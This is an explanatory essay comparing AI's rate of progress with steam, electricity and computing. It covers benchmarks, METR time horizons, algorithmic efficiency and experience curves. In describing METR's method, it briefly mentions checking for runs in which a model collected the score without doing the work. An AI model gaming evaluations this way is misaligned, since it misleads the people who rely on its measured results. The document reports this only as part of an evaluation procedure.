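# Comparing the Pace of AI Progress with Earlier Technologies and with Other Species Learning to Talk

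## Separating capability, use and economic effect

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing, translation or mathematics. Researchers have pursued it since the middle of the twentieth century, but most of the public first encountered it in late 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. People have argued ever since over whether AI is advancing faster than earlier technologies did. Both sides cite the history of steam power, electricity and the computer, but some people think a better comparison would be another species learning to communicate at a human level. The question matters for planning because societies had decades to adjust to the older technologies, and plans that assume decades will fail if the change takes years.

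Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote about jobs in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, "The pace of progress in AI is much faster than for previous technological revolutions." Workers displaced by machines in the past eventually found other work, and he gave speed as one of several reasons to doubt that the adjustment will go as well this time. He argued that speed would make the transition more painful, because people and labour markets react slowly, but not that speed alone would stop employment from recovering.

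His sentence can mean three things. The first is that capability, or what a technology can do under test whether or not anyone uses it, rises faster. The second is that people and organisations adopt the technology faster. The third is that the economy changes faster, in its output, wages and kinds of work. Amodei holds a version of each. He thinks businesses are adopting AI much faster than they adopted any previous technology, and that sustained economic growth of 10–20% a year may be possible. But he distinguishes between the three. In one footnote he allows that many social consequences may arrive a few years after the technology. In another he doubts that productivity gains from AI explain much of American growth yet, and attributes that growth to spending on data centres in anticipation of later gains.

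His example of speed is computer code. In two years, he wrote, AI models went from barely completing a single line to writing all or nearly all the code of some programmers, including engineers at Anthropic. This is evidence of both capability and use, because how much code engineers hand over depends on their habits and their trust in the model as well as on its skill, and Anthropic's engineers are not typical users. A footnote gives clearer evidence of capability, reporting that Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human candidate ever had on an engineering test that Anthropic often gives to applicants. But the passage has no comparable example from the past and gives no rate of improvement for the steam engine or the electric motor, so it provides no basis for the word "faster".

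The AI in these examples is mostly the large language model. Developers train it to continue very large amounts of text, then train it further to converse and carry out tasks. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a model works. The model breaks its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that encodes its meaning. It adjusts those numbers layer by layer, based on the surrounding tokens, and then predicts the next token. Similar methods produce computer code, images and chemical structures. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a keyboard and mouse, to work through a task in many steps. Amodei expects that people will eventually be able to give an agent a job lasting days or weeks and leave it to work, as they would a capable employee.

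### Invention, innovation and diffusion

People who study technology usually divide its history into stages. Invention produces a new method or device, innovation turns it into products people can buy and use, and diffusion is the spread of those products into regular use by people and organisations. Most effects on the whole economy appear only once diffusion is under way.

*General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) shows that electricity was in use well before it raised productivity. Thomas Edison invented his incandescent bulb in 1879, and the first large central power station was operating at Pearl Street in New York by 1882. The first hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls started up in 1894. The paper dates the start of the electrical era to about that year, when electricity reached one percent of the horsepower in the median American manufacturing industry. Productivity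 began to rise only after 1915, 36 years after the bulb, once factories had machines with their own motors and power grids were widespread. Adoption levelled off around 1929.

A technology can improve quickly but spread slowly. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the computer era from 1971, when Intel released the first microprocessor, and find that the price of information technology fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity had. Patents and trademarks also surged more strongly. Yet computers spread more slowly than electricity did. Some industries adopted them early, while others made little use of them until after 1985. One explanation the economists offer is that rapid improvement can itself delay adoption, because a firm that expects a much cheaper machine in two years has a reason to wait. If that is right, evidence that AI's capability is rising quickly does not by itself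 show that its use will rise quickly, and for some buyers it may be a reason to expect slower adoption.

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan applies the same stages to AI in his lecture slides *AI as Normal Technology*. He splits diffusion into early adoption by individuals and later adaptation by organisations and institutions. For each stage, he gives a separate measure and the factors that slow it.

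| Stage | Example from AI | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a tool helps its users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
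| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Results for AI already differ between individual tasks and whole companies. Baily and colleagues cite field studies in which call-centre workers became 14% more productive with an AI assistant and programmers finished tasks almost 56% faster. They also cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. Both findings can be true, because a task with a large gain may be a small part of what a company does, and the company may not yet have reorganised to make use of the gain.

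### What makes a technology general-purpose

Most comparisons set AI beside steam power, electricity and the computer because economists class these as general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed three criteria for such a technology, which Jovanovic and Rousseau restate. It spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving and so keeps lowering costs for its users, and makes it easier to invent and produce new products or processes. Almost any technology does each of these to some extent, as Jovanovic and Rousseau admit, so being general-purpose is a matter of degree.

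Baily and colleagues use the light bulb and the dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, to explain why it matters whether a technology is general-purpose. The bulb made workplaces safer and easier to see in, which raised output per hour, but that direct gain stopped growing once every workplace had bulbs. The dynamo contributed to growth for longer because it let manufacturers rearrange their factories and prompted a string of further inventions. Baily and colleagues find that generative AI resembles the dynamo on all three criteria, and that it also resembles the compound microscope, which made research more productive. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, likewise classes AI as a general-purpose technology, and notes that the largest gains from electricity came through other industries rather than the electricity industry itself.

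Economists can agree that AI is a general-purpose technology and still disagree about how soon it will affect the economy. Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of such technologies that runs from the domestication of plants to the internet, and they share no common pace. Electricity met all three criteria and still took a generation to show up in productivity. An article in the magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025) suggests, based on the computer's record, that AI will affect productivity sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, even if the growth that follows is unspectacular. *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab whose signatories include sixteen Nobel laureates, warns that AI could bring an economic transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. The IMF article's claim is only about speed, while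 the Stanford warning is also about size. Present growth figures cannot confirm that warning because it concerns what could happen.

### Two camps

In April 2025, Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute, and its title gave one side of the wider dispute its name. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to be transformative in the same way. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) writes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that a normal technology may bring financial bubbles, monopolies, lost occupations and a dangerous early period before regulation catches up. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

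In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that "impacts will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, and that a better model does not remove the obstacles at that point, which include regulation, habit and the structure of organisations. They can therefore accept Amodei's claim about capability, but they reject the claim about use. They object that its supporters confuse deployment with diffusion: a company can make a new model available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that does not show how many use it, for how long or for what. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) again argued that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of social transformation.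 Lee Vinsel, who writes the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), went further at a conference of historians the same month, calling the way people are adopting generative AI so normal as to be boring.

The AI Futures Project takes the opposing view. Its forecasters are known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human abilities within a few years. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they expect AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement at some point in the next two to ten years, with AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. They think this would carry capability past most of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They also dispute Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion, which drew evidence from cautious institutions, such as hospitals that buy software to predict sepsis. The forecasters reply that doctors now consult ChatGPT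 on their own initiative, often without any decision by the hospital, and that the boldest users will set the speed of adoption. A general system that works somewhat like a human assistant needs little installation. In any case, their forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and the military, and the companies at least face few of the usual barriers.

The two camps disagree about causes, but each concedes a good deal to the other. Members of both wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* together for Asterisk in November 2025. In it, the forecasters grant that AI will behave as a normal technology, with fairly gradual diffusion, until what the essay calls strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. They had already granted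 in their own reply that some users will hold out for a long time and that progress will be continuous, though steep. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that if anyone builds and deploys strong AGI within the decade, the result will not be normal at all. They had already written in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

Test scores will not settle the disagreement, because both camps expected AI systems to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Both also accept that such scores overstate practical usefulness, though they disagree about how much. They also disagree about how strong AGI would arise. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would have to learn from long contact with the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop, while the forecasters expect a sharp acceleration once AI automates AI research. Thompson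 observed in May 2026 that American economic growth was average and unemployment still under 5%. These figures are consistent with the normal view, but they are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because the forecasters would also expect them before strong AGI.

### Questions to ask of a claim about pace

Capability, use and economic effect are separate stages, so a claim about one needs evidence about that stage. For example, flat productivity doesn't show that test scores have stopped rising, and the number of people who have tried a chatbot doesn't show that productivity has grown.

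The choice of measure can reverse a ranking even when the stage is clear. Computing beats electricity by a factor of at least 100 on the fall in price, but electricity wins on the speed of adoption. For adoption, though, Jovanovic and Rousseau had to track electricity by its share of factory horsepower and computing by its share of the capital stock, which are different kinds of quantity. Anyone who claims that AI is faster should name something that people could, at least in principle, also have measured for the older technology.

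The comparison also depends on which past cases the speaker has in mind. "Previous technological revolutions" might include the waterwheel or only the internet, and it is easy to show that AI is moving faster than the slowest of them. The fair procedure is to choose the cases for a stated reason before looking at how fast each one progressed.

The measured pace of a technology also depends on which years are counted. Amodei's January essay says in one passage that AI could barely write a line of code two years earlier, and in another that this was three years earlier. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June essay (Amodei, 2026), gives four years for the rise from barely a coherent line to most of the code at major AI companies. The end points differ slightly, but if the amount of progress is roughly equal, the average speed over four years is half the speed over two. Electricity took 50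 years to spread if counted from Edison's bulb and 35 if counted from Niagara. AI could be counted from 2017, when researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, or from late 2022, when ChatGPT was released. A comparison that counts electricity from the bulb should count AI from 2017 at the latest.

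## Measuring how fast AI capability rises

A start date gives only the time over which AI has improved. Calculating a speed also requires an amount of improvement, and capability has no natural unit for measuring that. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts capability with temperature. One degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer, but no scale for AI has steps of equal size in that sense. A test can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much or how many times better. Claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" require that information.

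Researchers therefore use substitutes, chiefly benchmark scores, indices that combine many benchmarks, time horizons and algorithmic efficiency. These measures give different rates of progress for the same models, and sometimes differently shaped curves.

### Benchmark scores and their limits

A benchmark score is usually the share of questions that a model answers correctly, so it cannot pass 100%. Once a model scores 90%, later models can gain at most ten more points, however much better they are. Models of different ability can also score the same at the bottom of the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's first two GPT models, which would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was much more capable. Two far stronger models, o1 and o3, would probably both score close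 to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

Most benchmarks stop being useful in this way within a few years, and some within months. The practical ceiling is often below 100%, because the answer key contains some errors. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts it near 93% for MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. Scores on a single benchmark therefore tend to stay low, climb steeply and flatten out. The flattening is weak evidence of a slowdown in AI progress, since it would happen even if models kept improving at the same rate. The steep climb is equally weak evidence of a sudden leap.

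### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Ho and colleagues, who work at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, get round this by linking tests together. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

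Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 real scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and the researchers fixed both using WinoGrande.

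On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The capability of the best available models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), and the trend is close to a straight line. The fit did not use release dates or computing power, so the method did not force the trend to be straight.

AI capability seems to have started rising faster in 2024. When Ho and colleagues allowed the line to change slope once, the change fell in April 2024, and the yearly gain rose from 0.35 units to 0.69. Their method found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none, so this result could be a false alarm. But Epoch AI, which keeps an updated version of the scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index, also finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024. Developers turned to reasoning models at roughly that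 time. These models learn to work through a problem at length before answering, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. A separate Epoch AI analysis found acceleration on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

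A single capability score also hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. The index is an average over the tests people chose to build, which in this collection lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

### Time horizons

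The most quoted substitute comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed to measure the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and to describe a model by the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

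1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
2. Each model attempts each task six times. Staff check for runs in which the model found a way to collect the score without doing the work.
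3. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The chance is high for short tasks and falls as they get longer.
4. The time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI works. The AI is typically several times faster on tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people in the comparison are new to the work, more like freelance contractors than employees who already know the project.

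Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a little more than a threefold rise each year. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that it had fallen to about 3.6 months. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours, or a little over three eight-hour working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

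METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months is roughly a tenfold increase per year, since a year contains about 3.33 doublings and 2 to the power 3.33 is about 10.

The two end points give a slower rate. Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, which over 20 months is one every 4.2 months, or about sevenfold growth a year. Some of the difference comes from rounding. The best model of March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon nearer 50 minutes, and starting there gives a doubling every 4.0 months. A trend fitted to many models also doesn't have to pass through the first and last ones.

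### What a new set of tasks does to the sum

A more serious problem is that the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks. METR had to change the set because the old one had become too easy, with few tasks long enough to tell the best models apart. In March, after joining METR, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that readings above 16 hours on the old set were unreliable.

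The new set has longer tasks, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the set are estimates. If those estimates are too long, the horizons are too long as well.

Errors of this kind matter much less when all the models are tested on the same tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's earlier analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate.

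Comparisons between two sets of tasks lack that protection. Suppose the new set overstates horizons by a factor of 2.3 relative to the old one. The 27 hours would then equal just under 12 on the old scale, and the doubling time over the 20 months would be 5.6 months instead of 4.2. If the new set understates horizons by the same factor, the doubling time would be 3.4 months. Estimates over shorter periods are almost useless. The rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to 27 hours in November implies a doubling time of nearly eight months, but using the bottom of Opus 4.6's confidence interval as the starting point gives less than four.

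The remedy is to run the same models on both sets. METR did this when it revised its tasks in January 2026, and the new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). Every doubling time in the range above is shorter than the original trend's seven months, so the evidence for rapid growth on this measure is much firmer than the evidence for a doubling time of exactly 3.6 months.

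Equal multiples of human time may also not be equal steps for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed that easy stretch by March 2025, so it cannot explain the growth since then.

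### How the unit shapes the answer

Suppose a task consists of steps, an AI gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing n steps is p multiplied by itself n times. Setting that equal to one half gives the 50% horizon in steps:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If p, the accuracy per step, rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the horizon grows from 69 steps to 693. The same improvement is a gain of less than one percentage point on a plot of accuracy per step and a tenfold increase on a plot of horizons.

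| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 2.1 | less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |

If a developer cut a model's error rate by 90% every year, accuracy would go from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 and appear to level off, even as the horizon grew exponentially. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) cite work in which Sinha and colleagues make the same point about real models, that shrinking gains in single-step accuracy can produce exponential growth in the length of task a model completes.

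Real tasks are more forgiving than this example because an agent can notice and fix mistakes. METR's later paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. The example correctly shows that reliability matters, but it leaves out the agent's ability to correct mistakes.

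The capability index shows the same dependence on units. Ho and colleagues matched their scores to METR's horizons and found that adding a fixed amount to the score multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. A gain of 0.55 units, a typical year's progress, corresponds to a horizon about 7.6 times as long. The same progress therefore appears as a straight line in index scores and an exponential in horizons, and nothing in the data shows that either is the true shape. Comparing AI's exponential with a straight line for an older technology requires showing that the difference comes from the technologies and not from the units.

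### Computing power and better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency avoids part of this problem because it counts arithmetic operations, which are a real unit. It measures how many operations developers need to train a model of a given capability, and how quickly that number falls. It also resembles measures engineers have long used for machines, such as the fuel an engine burns for a given amount of work, so it suits historical comparison better than a test score does.

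To estimate how fast algorithms improve, Ho and colleagues had to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more computation. They looked at families of Meta's Llama models, in which models of different sizes share the same training recipe. Only the computation changes within a family, so the differences in score show how much extra computation raises capability. They then calculated how much of the best models' progress extra computation could not explain, and attributed that part to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

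The estimate is very uncertain. It rests on three families of four models each, with central figures of fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold. Including statistical error, the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. The researchers also assumed that a new technique saves the same proportion at every scale, but had too little data to test this. On the central estimate, better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the total gain.

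Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives algorithms a larger role. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their computation had typically been too high. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply points out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. If outsiders also overestimated the computation behind earlier models, estimates such as the sixfold figure are probably too low. Kaplan nevertheless calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource"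 for AI research.

His article responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use another measure, pretraining loss, to help pace AI development. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. It is precise, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after that stage, but it doesn't capture anything the model learns later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists three successive Claude Sonnet models that had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A chart of loss alone would therefore miss much of the progress from reasoning models.

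### The dispute over exponential growth

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data did not establish exponential growth. They fitted a single S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where it stops getting steeper, was 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth was already slowing.

They also offered an explanation in which an AI system's horizon is the product of the base model's ability and a boost from training it to reason, each following its own S-curve. By their account, base models improved quickly until around November 2024, when their improvement slowed. Reasoning then became the main source of gains, and its improvement would start to slow around June 2026. They proved that several staggered S-curves multiplied together can look exponential until the last one levels off, so a series of separate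 breakthroughs could be mistaken for a single steady trend.

Their curves fitted the data more closely than METR's exponential, but the comparison favoured them. They scored the fit by errors in the horizon itself, which gives the longest horizons most of the weight, whereas METR had fitted its line to logarithms. Their two-part model also had more parameters, and they tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it. They acknowledged all of this and said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to replace them.

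In response to such suggestions, METR argues that a logistic curve is a poor choice while growth shows no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

We can test the single S-curve against later results. It levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, June 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for the models on either side of that date as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, so the curve implied a ceiling between three and five hours. Opus 4.6 passed that ceiling within months, with even the bottom of its confidence interval at 5.3 hours.

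The two-part model's forecast stayed close to METR's for longer, until about July 2026, and then flattened. METR's November report, which covers newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, shows no flattening. The change of tasks makes the exact growth rate uncertain, but only a very large error could make a plateau look like a doubling time of 3.6 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

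The forecast of an early plateau has therefore failed so far. The idea behind it is harder to refute, because Ge and colleagues said new breakthroughs could keep growth going, so any continued growth can be attributed to a breakthrough. Their more lasting point is that the past trend does not guarantee the next breakthrough.

### Reliability and ordinary work

A system that fails half the time is of limited use for work that nobody checks. METR also publishes horizons at 80% success, which are much shorter. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. The step model above predicts about a third, so GPT-5's success rate fell more gradually as tasks got longer than that model predicts.

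METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. In the step model, a system with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes. In response to the complaint about reliability, METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends and that it expects the same at higher success rates. If so, the choice of threshold greatly changes the length of the horizon but has little effect on its growth rate. The growth rate is the relevant measure for comparing pace, but someone deciding whether to leave an AI alone with a job needs to know the horizon's length.

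The measured time horizon depends as much on the type of task as on the threshold. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it has found that agents do worse on messier work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons in those fields also grew exponentially, but their lengths were very different. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

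*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such charts with data from inside two AI companies. According to Faisal, Naam estimates that the horizon at 80% success on the work that staff actually assign is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google DeepMind. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

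He records three objections. The extrapolations start from scores on a capability index, which may be a poor guide to horizons. Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be well ahead of the other two companies. Some of the tasks may also be impossible, which could matter a great deal at an 80% threshold, because if more than a fifth of requests of a given length are impossible, no model can reach 80% on them. Still, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, so the gap in level is well supported, but the claim about slower growth is based on a few months at one company.

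METR's November report also included tasks that a computer cannot score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks. Even so, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are still too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time for models' judgement.

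## Measuring earlier technologies in the same way

To say that AI is improving faster than an earlier technology, we need a rate for the earlier technology as well. The procedure resembles the one for AI: choose a measure of performance, collect dated values, and find the yearly growth that fits them best. With just two values, P₁ and P₂, n years apart, the sums are:

yearly growth = (P₂ / P₁)^(1/n) − 1

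doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + yearly growth)

Conffab's *Horses* (2025), which compares AI with the engines that replaced horses, says steam engines improved by 20% a decade for 200 years. That is about 1.8% a year, or a doubling every 38 years. *Exponential improvements in steam engines*, a personal web page that draws on a display by a University of Calgary professor, implies a lower rate of 1.2% a year, because each engine needed half as much coal for the same work as the one about 60 years before it. Over two centuries, an engine would become 38 times as good at the higher rate and ten times as good at the lower one. Neither source is strong, but both rates are far below those of modern electronics.

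With more data, researchers usually plot the logarithm of performance against time, so that steady exponential growth becomes a straight line, and measure the line's slope. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) instead averages the year-to-year changes in the logarithm, which gave better forecasts, especially over short periods. But when the changes are added up, the intermediate values cancel out, so the average depends only on the first and last values, and an unusual year at either end distorts it.

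Finding a unit that keeps its meaning is often harder. Farmer and Lafond give electricity as a good example, because people can compare the price of a kilowatt-hour across power stations and decades, although cleaner and safer generation costs more. Television is a harder case, since a modern set is much better than an early one.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip had been doubling every year. He later thought the pace had slowed, and people now usually quote a doubling every two years, or about 41% a year. In its general form, Moore's law states that the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year:

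cost = B × e^(−mt)

Here t is the time in years, B is a constant and m is the rate of decline.

Wright's law goes back to Theodore Paul Wright's 1936 study of what aeroplanes cost to build. It relates cost to experience instead of time:

cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is the total number of units produced so far, and w determines how strongly experience lowers cost. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so if w is 0.32, the cost falls by 20% per doubling. Wright attributed this to workers becoming more practised and getting better tools. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he looked only at improvements in manufacturing a fixed design. Later researchers have also applied his formula to technologies whose designs change.

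If Moore's law is right about the cause, progress depends on time alone, but if Wright's law is right, people can speed it up by producing more. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because, when total output grows exponentially at a rate g, substituting that growth into Moore's law produces Wright's law, with w = m/g. For example, if output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost falls by about 11% a year, a steady rate that also fits Moore's law.

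Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). For each technology, they had 10 to 39 years of production figures and inflation-adjusted costs. They fitted each formula to the data before a past year, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs, then repeated this from other starting years. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. Typical errors work out to a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly three after twenty. The two laws did almost equally well because production had grown roughly exponentially in nearly every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly better, and the two laws' forecasts were usually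 wrong in the same direction.

These results weaken the argument that AI must be special because it improves exponentially. Computer hardware improved much faster than most of the other technologies, but they improved exponentially too, including beer and offshore gas pipelines. Anyone arguing that AI is an exception has to base the argument on how fast it improves.

Not every technology improves, however. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil and American corn, because the data showed no statistically significant fall in cost. Nuclear electricity had become more expensive. Both studies used whatever data was available, and people probably keep better records of technologies that succeed.

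Wright's law also suggests that AI improved so quickly per year partly because developers added computation quickly. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation used to train leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, so horizons grew by about 70% with each doubling of computation. If a technology's cost falls by 20% each time output doubles, a dollar buys 25% more after each doubling. AI still improved faster by this measure, but its lead is much smaller than in a comparison of yearly rates. The comparison is rough because the computation used to train one model is not the same as an industry's total output, and better algorithms also lengthened horizons.

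### Lighting and computing over the long run

Most of these series cover no more than a few decades. The economist William Nordhaus assembled much longer ones for lighting and computing. Lighting is suited to long comparisons because light from a wood fire and from a fluorescent tube can both be measured in lumens. His lighting series, from a 1998 study and republished in Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019), runs from 100,000 BCE to 1992. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, a modern bulb produces 1,000 lumen-hours of light in 54 minutes.

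According to HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now*, Nordhaus estimated that people in the Palaeolithic worked 58 hours, mostly gathering wood, for the same amount of light. By 1800 it took about five hours. If the 58 hours belong to the start of the series, the work needed halved roughly once every 29,000 years.

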